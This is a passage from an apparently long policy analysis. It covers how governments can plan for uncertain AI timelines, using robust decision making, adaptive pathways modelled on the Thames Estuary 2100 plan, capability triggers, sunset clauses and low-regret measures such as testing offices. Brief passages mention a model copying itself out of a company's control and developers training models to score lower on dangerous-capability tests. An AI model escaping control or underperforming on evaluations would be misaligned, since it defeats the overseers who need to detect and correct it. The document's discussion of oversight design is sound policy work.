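If the credible estimates run from 0.2 to 0.6, open diffusion is safest, because it never gives up more than 4 units. If they run from 0.2 to 0.8, the adaptive policy is safest, giving up at most 31. So people who can't agree on a probability may still need to agree on which forecasts are credible. Ord's and Kokotajlo's estimates from early 2026 both fall within the narrower range, which would favour open diffusion in this invented example. The more aggressive forecasts that followed METR's report on Anthropic could extend the range far enough to favour the adaptive policy.

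Lempert and colleagues take a similar position. They accept probabilities but think they are more useful late in an analysis, when only a few important uncertainties remain. They recommend asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. This seems to be the best answer to the Bayesian objection, and it means that forecasts still matter. Some forecasters have better records than others, so ignoring forecasts would discard useful information.

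A disagreement about values can be harder to handle than one about probabilities. The original table gives open diffusion a payoff of 0 on short timelines, but someone who fears concentrated power more than misuse would give it a higher payoff. If that payoff is above 55, open diffusion has a lower maximum regret than the original adaptive policy. More accurate forecasts wouldn't change this person's mind. Lempert and colleagues therefore test policies against several value systems as well as many futures.

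### Attempts to apply these methods to AI

Several people have proposed using these methods for AI policy, but as of late 2026 none of the proposals seems to have led to results like Robalino and Lempert's.

*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an Effective Altruism Forum tutorial series for AI governance researchers, recommends simulating governments, companies and users as agents that follow their own rules and react to one another, then searching tens of thousands of futures for robust policies. It sketches how one might apply this method to unfair AI systems and to existential risk. The author calls the sketches rough and preliminary, and they contain no simulation results.

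A more recent proposal on the forum LessWrong is to build an open-source model that AI policy organisations could adapt to test their own plans. Its author knew of nobody doing this kind of modelling for AI governance. The author compares ordinary scenario planning to preparing for a game of Othello by working out the most likely sequence of moves, preparation that becomes useless as soon as the opponent plays a different move. If many organisations relied on the same model, they could all make the same mistakes.

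Governments might find it easier to use robust decision making first for crisis preparation, which doesn't require a model of the whole economy, than for choosing between strict controls and open diffusion. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that American and British agencies already work out what they would need in many different emergencies, and recommends doing the same for AI. A broad set of scenarios would produce a list of needs far longer than any government could afford, so the paper favours capabilities that are valuable in many futures or that give cheap protection against the worst ones. It suggests robust decision making as a way to choose among them.

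Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, doubts that standard decision theory suits public policy on AI, because officials may not know all their options, all the possible outcomes or even exactly what counts as AI. She recommends paying attention to how people frame a decision and when they make it, but offers no model. She writes mainly about the use of narrow AI in public services. She thinks one can't expect time or new information to remove this uncertainty. That is too pessimistic about timelines, since each year without transformative AI rules out the forecasts that expected it by then. Her claim is more convincing for disagreements over values and definitions.

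The best-developed practical method uses one detailed scenario instead of thousands of simulations. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, AI Futures Project asks anyone who proposes a policy to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether each government or company is following its own incentives. For example, someone who wants the United States to win a race to AGI must explain what the country would do with a one-year lead while China raced to catch up.

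The group found a problem in its own plans this way. It had written a scenario in which the United States and China agreed to pause, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and this changed what it considered urgent. The exercise can also test a policy against a different timeline. One suggested question is what happens if timelines are longer and China has time to build its own chip supply.

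Scenario scrutiny can expose a missing step that a payoff table would hide, but it can't show how often a policy fails. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that people may become too attached to the one future they have described, so it writes several scenarios and recommends policies that would also work in many other futures. But a handful of scenarios by one group will probably share the group's assumptions. Lempert and colleagues wanted to solve this problem by using large numbers of diverse futures.

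In one quantitative study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race to AGI as a series of games and works out the players' most likely actions and payoffs. This helps predict how a rival might respond to a policy, but game theory looks for the strategies players will settle on, given their payoffs. Robust decision making would vary those payoffs and look for a policy that did acceptably well across them.

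Lifland's estimates of how much waiting periods would delay a superhuman AI researcher come closer to robust decision making, because they use a model to run the same policy through many possible futures. But the results are medians based on one group's beliefs, and they measure only the length of the delay. To complete the method, someone would have to run the model with sceptics' assumptions as well, add the downsides of waiting and the response of other countries, and report the futures in which each policy does badly. The hardest part would be valuing the outcomes, since nobody has measured what a year's delay is worth or how much harm an unnecessary one would do.

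## Can a policy be written to change as the evidence comes in?

A government that plans to start with light rules and tighten them later must be able to tell when to act and still have time to do so. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that this is hard because by the time governments know what harm a technology does, companies, jobs and other technologies depend on it. In 1905, for instance, a city could have kept cars out of its centre at little expense, but few people foresaw the smog and congestion. By 1965 both were obvious, and the suburbs had grown up around the car.

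Short timelines make the Collingridge dilemma worse, because the period when policymakers know enough to act and can still change the technology's course might last only months. Collingridge recommended choosing measures that are easy to correct and looking for mistakes early. He didn't expect better forecasts to solve the dilemma.

### Adaptive planning

Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave turned this advice into a procedure in *Adaptive policies, policy analysis, and policy-making* (2001). Planners choose a basic policy and list the ways it could fail. They deal with likely side effects immediately and hedge against the less certain ones. They then choose signposts (facts to monitor) and triggers (the values at which someone must act). Reaching a trigger may call for a small correction or, if the policy's basic assumptions no longer hold, a complete reassessment.

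Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues added a kind of map in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Every measure eventually stops meeting its goals, sooner if conditions change faster. Planners work out which other measures could take over at that point and draw the possible sequences like a metro map, with stations where one can switch measures. The map shows which early steps keep many later options open and which rule some out.

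### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The best-known plan of this kind protects London from flooding. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes it as the first British strategy to manage tidal flooding across a range of climate futures. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, opened in 1984, and its designers expected it to last until 2030. When the agency began planning in 2002, nobody knew how fast the sea would rise. The planners worked out how much it would have to rise before each measure became necessary, instead of building for the worst case. One of their original pathways began like this.

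| Rise in sea level | Measure |
|---|---|
| 20–30 cm | Raise the smaller flood defences along the estuary |
| 60–70 cm | Rotate the barrier's gates further and restore high walls upstream |
| 80–90 cm | Improve the barrier and raise the defences downstream |

The pathways didn't diverge until the sea had risen by more than 50 cm, so the planners could postpone the expensive choice between them. During the project, scientists cut the most extreme scenario for the rise in water levels by 2100 from 4.2 metres to 2.7 metres, but this didn't change what the agency needed to do first.

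The planners also estimated how long each measure would take to build. Subtracting this lead time from the date the measure would be needed gives the decision point, the latest date for choosing it. The 2012 plan expected the barrier to protect London until 2070 and scheduled the decision on its future for 2050. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials review evidence such as sea level and the condition of the defences every five years, and update the plan every ten.

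The first full update, in 2023, moved the decision on the barrier from 2050 to 2040. It also brought the deadline for raising the upstream defences forward from 2065 to 2050 (Environment Agency, *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*). The earlier plan had favoured either upgrading the barrier or building a new one further downstream, at Long Reach. By 2023 the options had become more similar in their costs and benefits, so the Environment Agency kept them all open. There are now seven options, and the agency will need rights to the land for all of them until it chooses one (Environment Agency, *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*).

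The dates may have to move again. Greenwich Wire (2026) reported in August that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates were closing more often than anticipated. The engineering institution IET put the price at £20 billion or more. The present plan allows 30 years from choosing an option in 2040 to having it in operation in 2070. With the same lead time, a replacement needed between 2050 and 2060 requires a decision between 2020 and 2030, so the decision may already be late. The lead time has also grown from the 20 years allowed in the 2012 plan.

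The Thames planners had advantages that AI policymakers lack. The sea rises slowly, the danger depends mainly on one variable, and the existing barrier gave them decades to learn. If even they can find that a decision is overdue, a government with short AI timelines should expect that too.

### A pathway for AI

A government could build up its ability to test AI models now, draft stricter controls without adopting them, and then adopt or drop them when agreed triggers occur. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers: AI that can complete multiweek software projects by itself, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. They think either would mean revising the assumptions behind longer timelines, but they don't attach particular controls to either trigger. The measures in this table are only an illustration.

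| Trigger | What the government does |
|---|---|
| None (now) | Gives independent evaluators access to unreleased models, drafts stricter controls and passes a law that allows officials to activate them |
| AI completes multiweek software projects | Requires frequent reports on research automation, stronger protection of model weights and waiting periods between models |
| AI automates more than half of AI research | Requires a licence for large training runs and seeks a joint slowdown with other governments |
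| Neither measure rises for two years | Lifts any controls it has activated and lets the remaining drafts lapse |

Help for workers needs a different trigger, such as a change in jobs, wages or productivity. But Sarma and colleagues warn that governments need years to legislate and fund better unemployment insurance or retraining. The schemes must therefore exist before the layoffs, even if nobody uses them until then.

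### Is there enough time between the trigger and the harm?

A pathway works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to implement < time from trigger to harm.

Suppose a government measures AI capabilities once a year, so that it discovers a trigger has been met six months late on average. Passing a law takes nine months and putting it into practice takes three, so the law takes effect 18 months after the trigger. Suppose also that AI becomes dangerous three doublings of the time horizon after the trigger. If the horizon doubles every four months, the danger arrives after 12 months, six months before the law takes effect.

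Measuring every three months would reduce the average delay to six weeks, and a law that officials can activate might reduce the decision to one month. The whole response would then take 5.5 months on average, or seven months if AI reaches the trigger just after a measurement. Seven months would be too late if AI doubles the pace of its own development, because the danger would then arrive after six. So Sarma and colleagues think that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

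Governments can act quickly when they already have the legal power. The June 2026 order against Anthropic took about a day, whereas a new compute threshold in California would need legislation and take about a year.

Instead of responding faster, a government can set an earlier trigger. If the response takes R months and the time horizon doubles every d months, the trigger should be no higher than the dangerous level divided by 2^(R/d). Suppose the dangerous level is a four-week project, or 160 working hours. With a 12-month response and a four-month doubling time, the trigger should be 160/8 = 20 hours. With a two-month doubling time, it should be 160/64 = 2.5 hours, which the best models had already passed in 2025. Cutting the response to six months would raise the trigger back to 20 hours. But an earlier trigger increases the chance that the government restricts AI that would have stayed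 harmless for years.

### Has AI already reached RAND's triggers?

The first trigger is hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours for a 50% success rate. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

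Suppose a multiweek project is one that would take a person two 40-hour weeks, and that the time horizon doubles every four months from February. Starting from 12 hours, AI reaches the trigger in January 2027. The two ends of the interval give dates of March 2026 and around the end of May 2027. If the trigger requires an 80% success rate, the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR measured for the Mythos preview in spring 2026 implies a date in late 2027. So the trigger might have come nine months ago or still be a year away, depending on statistical noise and on what counts as completing a project.

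Evidence from real work suggests that AI hasn't clearly reached it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but under human direction. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

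The second trigger depends even more on the definition, because "more than half" can be read in several ways using two reports. In November, OpenAI updated its figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates for October, which count only tasks that agents completed without human help.

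| Possible measure at OpenAI | Latest figure | Date it passes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents' share of total working time | 76% (August) | about June 2026 |
| Success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 46% (October) | about the end of November 2026 |
| Success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 35% (October) | about March 2027 |

*The first figure comes from OpenAI's estimate of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. The last two dates assume that success rates keep rising at their average pace since March.*

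None of these is quite what Sarma and colleagues mean. Working time includes hours that agents spend on failed attempts, and researchers presumably give agents tasks they expect the agents to manage. The success rates also differ greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents are good at monitoring training runs but fail about 75% of tasks that involve writing code to run models, and that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

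Agents also seem weakest at deciding what to study. High-level planning made up very little of their output at OpenAI. In November, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone who counts hours of work would say AI passed the trigger in June, but someone who thinks choosing the right question is the essence of research would say it is not close.

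### Do triggers change policy?

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as tripwires. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks designed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their importance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They recommend explicit triggers, but want officials to use them to reassess policy rather than to commit to a particular response.

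The milestones they mention are weak evidence against prepared responses, because no government had decided in advance how to respond to them. Reassessment alone does little to shorten the time a government takes to decide. A reasonable compromise would be a trigger that automatically activates a temporary control, which officials must confirm, change or cancel within, say, 90 days.

AI companies already make *if-then commitments*, which require stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers and firm promises to withhold models that lack the required safeguards.

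OpenAI had to apply its commitment on 7 August 2026, when preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for hacking. The company restricted Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. Researchers used most of the freed computing power for other models, so the total fell by only about 2%, judging by OpenAI's percentages. The commitment quickly changed how the company handled a potentially dangerous model, but a similar trigger would do little to slow AI development as a whole unless it also covered the other models.

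### Mengesha's registry of planned responses

A company's if-then commitment covers only that company's conduct. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. Cloud providers, electricity companies and several governments might have to respond, and they would be discussing it with one another for the first time.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority with an independent panel to choose the scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would test the plans in exercises and look for gaps and conflicts between them. It could keep the plans confidential.

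The registry could discourage empty promises by rewarding good plans with government contracts or access to public computing power. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred.

The case for sharing plans draws partly on experiments about climate change. When players know how much they must contribute to prevent a catastrophe, they often cooperate. When they are unsure of that amount, cooperation collapses, even though they all want to avoid the catastrophe. Mengesha thinks AI developers have the same problem, because each expects too little from the others. However, a registry would show developers what their rivals would do, but not where the dangerous threshold is, so it would remove only part of the uncertainty.

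A registry would mainly help governments and companies decide faster. It could start with a few scenarios and volunteers, and Mengesha argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later. Mengesha also warns that it could fail if companies file plans they do not intend to follow, lobby for easy scenarios, or assume that having a plan means being prepared. The bonds would also need someone to rule on whether a trigger had occurred, which is probably the hardest part.

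### Gamed measures and disputed triggers

Measurements that trigger AI restrictions are easier to manipulate than the sea levels that trigger work on a flood barrier, because a company can train its model to score lower on a test. If restrictions on its research began at 50% automation, an AI company would also have a reason to define "automation" narrowly, or to have a person approve work that AI has already finished. OpenAI's success rates come from its own automated classifier, which leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Leaving them out is sensible for research, but a regulator couldn't safely let the company make that choice.

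Independent evaluators with secret, frequently updated tests would make cheating harder. Sarma and colleagues also want developers to measure research automation in a standard format, but expect companies to hesitate to share results unless competitors do too. Using several measures also helps, because a company is less likely to be able to distort them all in the same direction.

Even honest measurements can lead to disputes over whether a policy's trigger has been met. Suppose the trigger were AI progress at twice its earlier pace. METR's best estimate for Anthropic would be exactly at the trigger. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range around that estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so even a regulator with full access might not have settled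 the dispute.

A law can specify who decides and what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a needless 90-day control does 1 unit of harm, and failing to act on a real danger does 20. The government should act if the probability that the danger is real is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the control were permanent and did 20 units of harm when needless, the threshold would be 50%. Temporary controls can therefore take effect at a much lower probability of danger, although Mengesha warns that repeated false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules.

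### Sunset clauses

A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It addresses the fear that emergency AI controls would last forever, and it shifts the political advantage from those who want to keep the law to those who want it to end. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for instance, would let either the United States or China prolong the halt by refusing to lift it. If the treaty had a sunset clause, either country could instead end the halt by refusing to renew it.

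The drawback is that a useful control may expire just before it is needed. In the earlier example, a restriction provides 12 units of benefit if it is in force when transformative AI arrives, and does 1 unit of harm for each year it is in force before then. If it expires after five years and AI arrives later, its net value is −5. That is much better than the −18 from a permanent restriction if AI arrives in year 30, but worse than the permanent restriction's 4 if AI arrives in year 8. Automatic expiry without renewal is the better choice only if AI arrives after year 17.

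Renewal votes are supposed to solve this, but legislators don't always base them on evidence. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set several surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made most of them permanent and kept renewing others until 2020. The American ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 after ten years. A sunset clause for AI controls would work better if the law required an independent report on the agreed indicators before each vote.

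Sunset clauses can also make a policy acceptable to people who expect longer timelines. The licensing scheme considered earlier does 10 units of good on short timelines and 10 of harm on long ones, so it breaks even when the probability of short timelines is 50%. If a sunset clause halves the harm without affecting the good, the break-even probability falls to 5/15, or 33%.

### Irreversible choices and option value

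Adaptive planning can't correct a decision that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. In such cases it may be worth giving something up to keep a choice open until more is known. Economists call the benefit of doing so *option value*. The Environment Agency keeps a choice open in this way when it secures land for barriers it may never build.

Suppose strict AI controls do 20 units of good if timelines are short and 10 units of harm if they are long, and the probability of short timelines is 30%. Adopting the controls now has an expected value of 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1, so a government that can't revisit its decision should reject them. Now suppose the government can fund evaluators and draft laws now, at a loss of 1 unit, and activate the controls later. If it has a 60% chance of activating them in time when timelines are short, and a 20% chance of activating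 them by mistake when timelines are long, the expected value is 0.3 × 0.6 × 20 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1.2, so it should make these preparations even though it shouldn't adopt the controls yet.

The value of waiting depends on acting in time. If the chance of acting in time falls from 60% to 40%, the value of waiting falls to zero. Waiting is also cautious only if it leaves the choice open. If a government postpones controls on open weights, developers may release the weights before it decides, so it might need to restrict releases temporarily to keep the option of a permanent restriction.

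### What are better forecasts worth?

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting supports a policy designed to change as evidence arrives, because it helps officials decide which indicators to watch and when to reconsider the policy.

In the strict controls example, a forecast could be valuable to a government that must either adopt the controls now or never adopt them. Without a forecast, it should reject them and get 0. A perfect forecast would let it adopt them only on short timelines, which is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6. A forecast that is right 80% of the time on either timeline is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 = 3.4. One that is right 60% of the time is worth 0.8, and the government should ignore any forecast that is right less than about 54% of the time.

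Forecasts are most useful to people who are close to their break-even probability, which is 33% in this example. Someone who puts short timelines at 90% would adopt the controls anyway, with an expected value of 17, and a perfect forecast would raise that only to 18. Better forecasts are therefore of little use to a campaigner or minister who is already certain, but they may be very useful to a divided legislature.

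To make forecasts more useful to officials, Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting what would happen under different policies. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether any action would change that probability. They also recommend running forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that officials can learn whose predictions to trust.

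Even forecasts over such short periods can go wrong. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By 5 March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. A government that had used her January forecast to schedule its next review for December would have relied on an outdated estimate for nine months. Letting new measurements bring a review forward is safer than relying on a date chosen in advance.

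## Which measures are worth taking whatever the timeline?

People who can test AI models would be useful to a government whether transformative AI arrived in 2028 or 2048, so it can hire them without a forecast. Policy researchers call such measures "no-regrets" or "low-regret". In practice, the label means that a measure does some good and little harm on every timeline, although a measure with literally no regret would have to be the best use of the money in every future.

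### RAND's two categories

Sarma and colleagues divide policies into those that are robust across scenarios and those that are "timeline-contingent", which make sense only on particular timelines. For governments, the robust policies are to build technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends in AI capabilities, and forums for international coordination. None of these depends on a particular design of AI. For example, an office that tests language models could retrain its staff if developers switched to another kind of AI.

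Strict near-term safety requirements assume that AI is coming soon, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs assumes that it will come later. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state such assumptions and revisit them as evidence accumulates.

Different areas of policy should respond to different evidence. Security policy should respond to what models can demonstrably do, even before they go on sale. Labour policy can wait for changes in jobs, wages and productivity, provided the support schemes already exist. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) summarises 26 RAND games on economic disruption, in which players also identified preparations that governments would need to make before a crisis. Innovation policy should continue whatever the forecasts, because research programmes and training take years to produce results.

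The advice on innovation is less neutral than it looks because it covers AI research and computing infrastructure as well as training. Lifland, who wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, would presumably regard public support for more capable models as harmful. If such support is harmful on short timelines but beneficial on long ones, this recommendation reverses with the timeline, despite being on a list of robust policies. Helping hospitals use existing AI doesn't raise this problem.

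Large language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' report, while the human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. Readers can check the forecasts it cites against their sources, but its sorting of policies is harder to check because it is a judgement, made without estimates of what each measure would cost or how long it would take. Other lists provide a partial check, although RAND published two of the three compared here.

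### Three other proposals

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, worry about what governments might do if they believe that the first country to build AGI will dominate the others permanently. Drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry, they want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival would have less to gain from aggression. The strategy is not meant to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

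*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique of the strategy, describes an agency to respond to hostile uses of AI, a national intelligence centre for AI, and work to harden and disperse infrastructure. The critic doubts the claim that these measures would be "relatively low-cost", because duplicating facilities wastes computing power and takes engineers away from other work.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) is more concerned with accidents. He uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems can combine in ways nobody foresaw. AI agents add fast, unpredictable behaviour to such systems, so Jackson expects accidents to continue even if developers try hard to prevent them.

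His recommendations range from households to national government. People could keep a bank account that their AI agents can't access. Companies could limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, and power companies could keep manual controls. Data centres could develop ways to shut down one customer's AI without disconnecting everyone else's. Local officials should find out before an emergency whether they can legally order such a shutdown.

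Jackson argues that resilience can also be a competitive advantage. A country that acquires advanced AI late might overtake the leader if it loses less to accidents. His example is a follower whose losses are 5% lower. If AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the leader loses 95 of that to accidents, the leader keeps 5 and the follower keeps 9.75. A follower that starts five years late then catches up just over ten years after the leader began. But if the leader loses only 20, it keeps 80 and the follower keeps 81, so catching up takes about 400 years.

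The advantage is therefore decisive only if accidents cancel out most of the benefits of AI, and Jackson accepts that it matters less in favourable futures. His example also assumes that the leader can't use its head start to get further ahead, as many people with short timelines expect it to. Resilience is easier to justify as protection. Better defences against epidemics would be useful even if AI never helped anyone make a biological weapon, and a hospital's backup system is useful whether a criminal or a faulty AI agent caused the failure.

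The third list comes from Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). In September 2025 the federation brought about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society to the US Capitol to discuss what the government could usefully do without knowing when AGI will arrive. It then drew up six options:

- definitions of advanced AI based on capabilities, with signposts to show when dangerous ones are near
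- independent government testing and safety standards
- war games and contingency plans
- secure channels through which AI companies can report incidents
- a coordination hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center
- closer cooperation with allies

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, co-hosted and funded the event. The participants were sceptical of a government "Manhattan Project" to build AGI.

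### Where the lists agree

| Measure | Sarma and colleagues | Frelinger and Mueller | Jackson | Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI models | Government evaluators with access before release | – | Independent assessments that insurers and users can trust | Government testing and standards |
| Watch for danger | Tracking of AI capabilities | Intelligence on foreign AI | Local warning systems and reports from the public | Signposts for dangerous capabilities |
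| Plan for crises | AI scenarios in contingency planning | An agency to develop countermeasures | Emergency exercises and fallbacks that don't use AI | War games and contingency plans |
| Share information | International forums | – | Warnings between government and industry | Channels to AI companies and allies |
| Withstand damage | – | Hardened and dispersed infrastructure | Measures at every level of society | – |

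*A dash means that the measure isn't a main part of the proposal.*

All of them want governments to watch for danger and plan for crises, though they have different dangers in mind. Frelinger and Mueller are mainly worried about a hostile state, and Jackson about a company whose AI agents go wrong. Resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour, is central to only two of the lists.

The common measures differ more in cost and speed than the shared label suggests.

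| Measure | Cost | Lead time | If AI comes soon | If AI comes late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing office | About $84 million a year | 1–2 years | May find dangers in time, but a pass could give false reassurance | Stays useful, but may grow too close to industry |
| Tracking and intelligence | Low to moderate | Months | Gives warning, but may alarm rivals | Produces some false alarms |
| Crisis planning | Low | Months | Speeds up decisions | Plans go out of date without regular exercises |
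| Information channels | Low | Weeks to months | Reduce misunderstandings, but could leak secrets | Little harm |
| Resilience | Low for backups, high for infrastructure | Months to many years | Only the quickest measures are ready | Helps against ordinary failures and disease |

*Apart from the budget for testing, the entries are rough judgements.*

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that Congress give CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year. They work at or with the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that had earlier recommended the same budget and a staff of 184. If an AI catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, the centre would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of one by 0.084 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,200. If transformative AI took twenty years to arrive, the total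 bill would be about $1.7 billion, a small loss for a government even if the centre never prevented anything.

The same argument doesn't support every kind of resilience. Rebuilding data centres and power networks to survive an attack could cost far more, and much of the money would be wasted if the attack never came. Governments unsure of the timeline should probably begin with cheap backups and with measures they already need for other reasons, such as disease surveillance.

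### What governments had done by late 2026

The United States already had a testing centre, CAISI, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but it was struggling. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST took over temporarily. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the "tiny" centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

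In June the House science committee advanced a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate law.

Britain seems to have got further with testing. Its AI Security Institute has piloted arrangements to examine models before release and published the comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills described earlier. But Sarma and colleagues include both countries' institutes among the evaluators that lack the resources to keep pace with AI developers.

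Tracking was also weak. Fist and colleagues report that the law doesn't require companies to disclose most of the information needed to judge how far AI has automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July and still a bill in early December, would make developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The American government's 2025 AI Action Plan set up a research hub to study AI's effects on work and plan for different levels of disruption.

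China has made similar plans. Jackson notes that the country's latest five-year plan discusses a system to manage AI risks throughout a model's life, and that a separate policy calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. These documents state intentions, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese officials could do in a crisis. The incident channel between the United States and China is a clearer step towards coordination.

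The technology for checking compliance with an international agreement is further behind. Fist and colleagues cite an optimistic count of barely 50 people working on it worldwide. They propose a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists to fund prototypes and build places to test them.

This record suggests that broad support does not make these measures easy. They face less organised opposition than a pause or a licensing scheme, but fewer people would be angry if a government neglected them.

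### Is the agreement real?

Lists like these may attract support because they leave the hard decisions open. The Federation of American Scientists offers its options for discussion only, and no participant had to endorse them. Almost anyone can support government testing if the proposal doesn't settle whether a failed test should block a release. "International coordination" can mean working with allies to stay ahead of China or working with China to slow down.

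*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) describes six types of strategy and suggests several no-regret steps as a foundation. Steps that fit several strategies are useful to a government that hasn't chosen one, but they don't give it a reason to prefer one of those strategies over the others.

Fist and colleagues are more specific. A measure qualifies for their list only if it does the following:

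- targets only AI development that could cause serious, irreversible harm
- slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous
- doesn't put cautious laboratories or countries at a disadvantage
- avoids creating a regulator that others are likely to misuse

These are good tests, but their list of low-regret policies also includes extending the American lead over China. If Manheim is right that a fight over hardware could do the most damage when AI is very close, that policy could do serious harm on short timelines. As the recommendations become more precise, it gets harder to keep them out of the disputes about export controls and international agreements.

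### Capture and racing

An evaluation office could end up serving the interests of the companies it tests. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to place staff inside AI companies and pay for some of the companies' safety research, perhaps by subsidising computing power. This would give officials much better information than they could get from outside, but it would also make them depend on the companies' goodwill, and some might hope to work for them later.

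Politicians can capture an office too. Fist and colleagues recommend that CAISI have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, so that its findings reach people who can act on them. But according to ABC News, CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House, and this had raised concerns about their independence. Such closeness also gives politicians more opportunity to suppress unwelcome results. Publishing test results by default would help, as would funding several evaluators in different institutions, an approach Sarma and colleagues recommend for forecasting.

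A testing office might also speed up the race. Companies could advertise a good test result, and a warning about a powerful model could persuade other governments to build their own, much as Campos feared that publicity about AGI would. In August, NIST (2026) announced that it had joined the Genesis Mission, a national effort to accelerate AI innovation. The same institute therefore promotes AI and houses CAISI, the office that looks for AI's dangers. This doesn't show that CAISI has compromised its testing, because the Genesis work belongs to NIST's centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure.

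Frelinger and Mueller's strategy has a similar problem. The anonymous critic points out that China could interpret protected data centres and new military agencies as preparation for a bid to dominate. The critic also notes that Frelinger and Mueller doubt a government could tell when a rival was close to AGI, yet rely on their intelligence centre to notice dangerous new uses of AI early enough to counter them. Specific weapons may be easier to detect than general progress, but that distinction needs a better defence because much AI development leaves few visible signs.

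### If AI comes soon

Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their preparations may not be ready if the shortest timelines are right. The critic of the Rideout strategy says resilience may not be enough if AI improves itself so quickly that other countries can never catch up. In that case, a country might get through the transition with its power stations intact but lose all its influence.

People who expect this want much stronger measures. Plan A from the AI Futures Project would slow development, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. A testing office and a few war games seem modest by comparison, because they could reveal that a model was dangerous without giving anyone the power to stop it.

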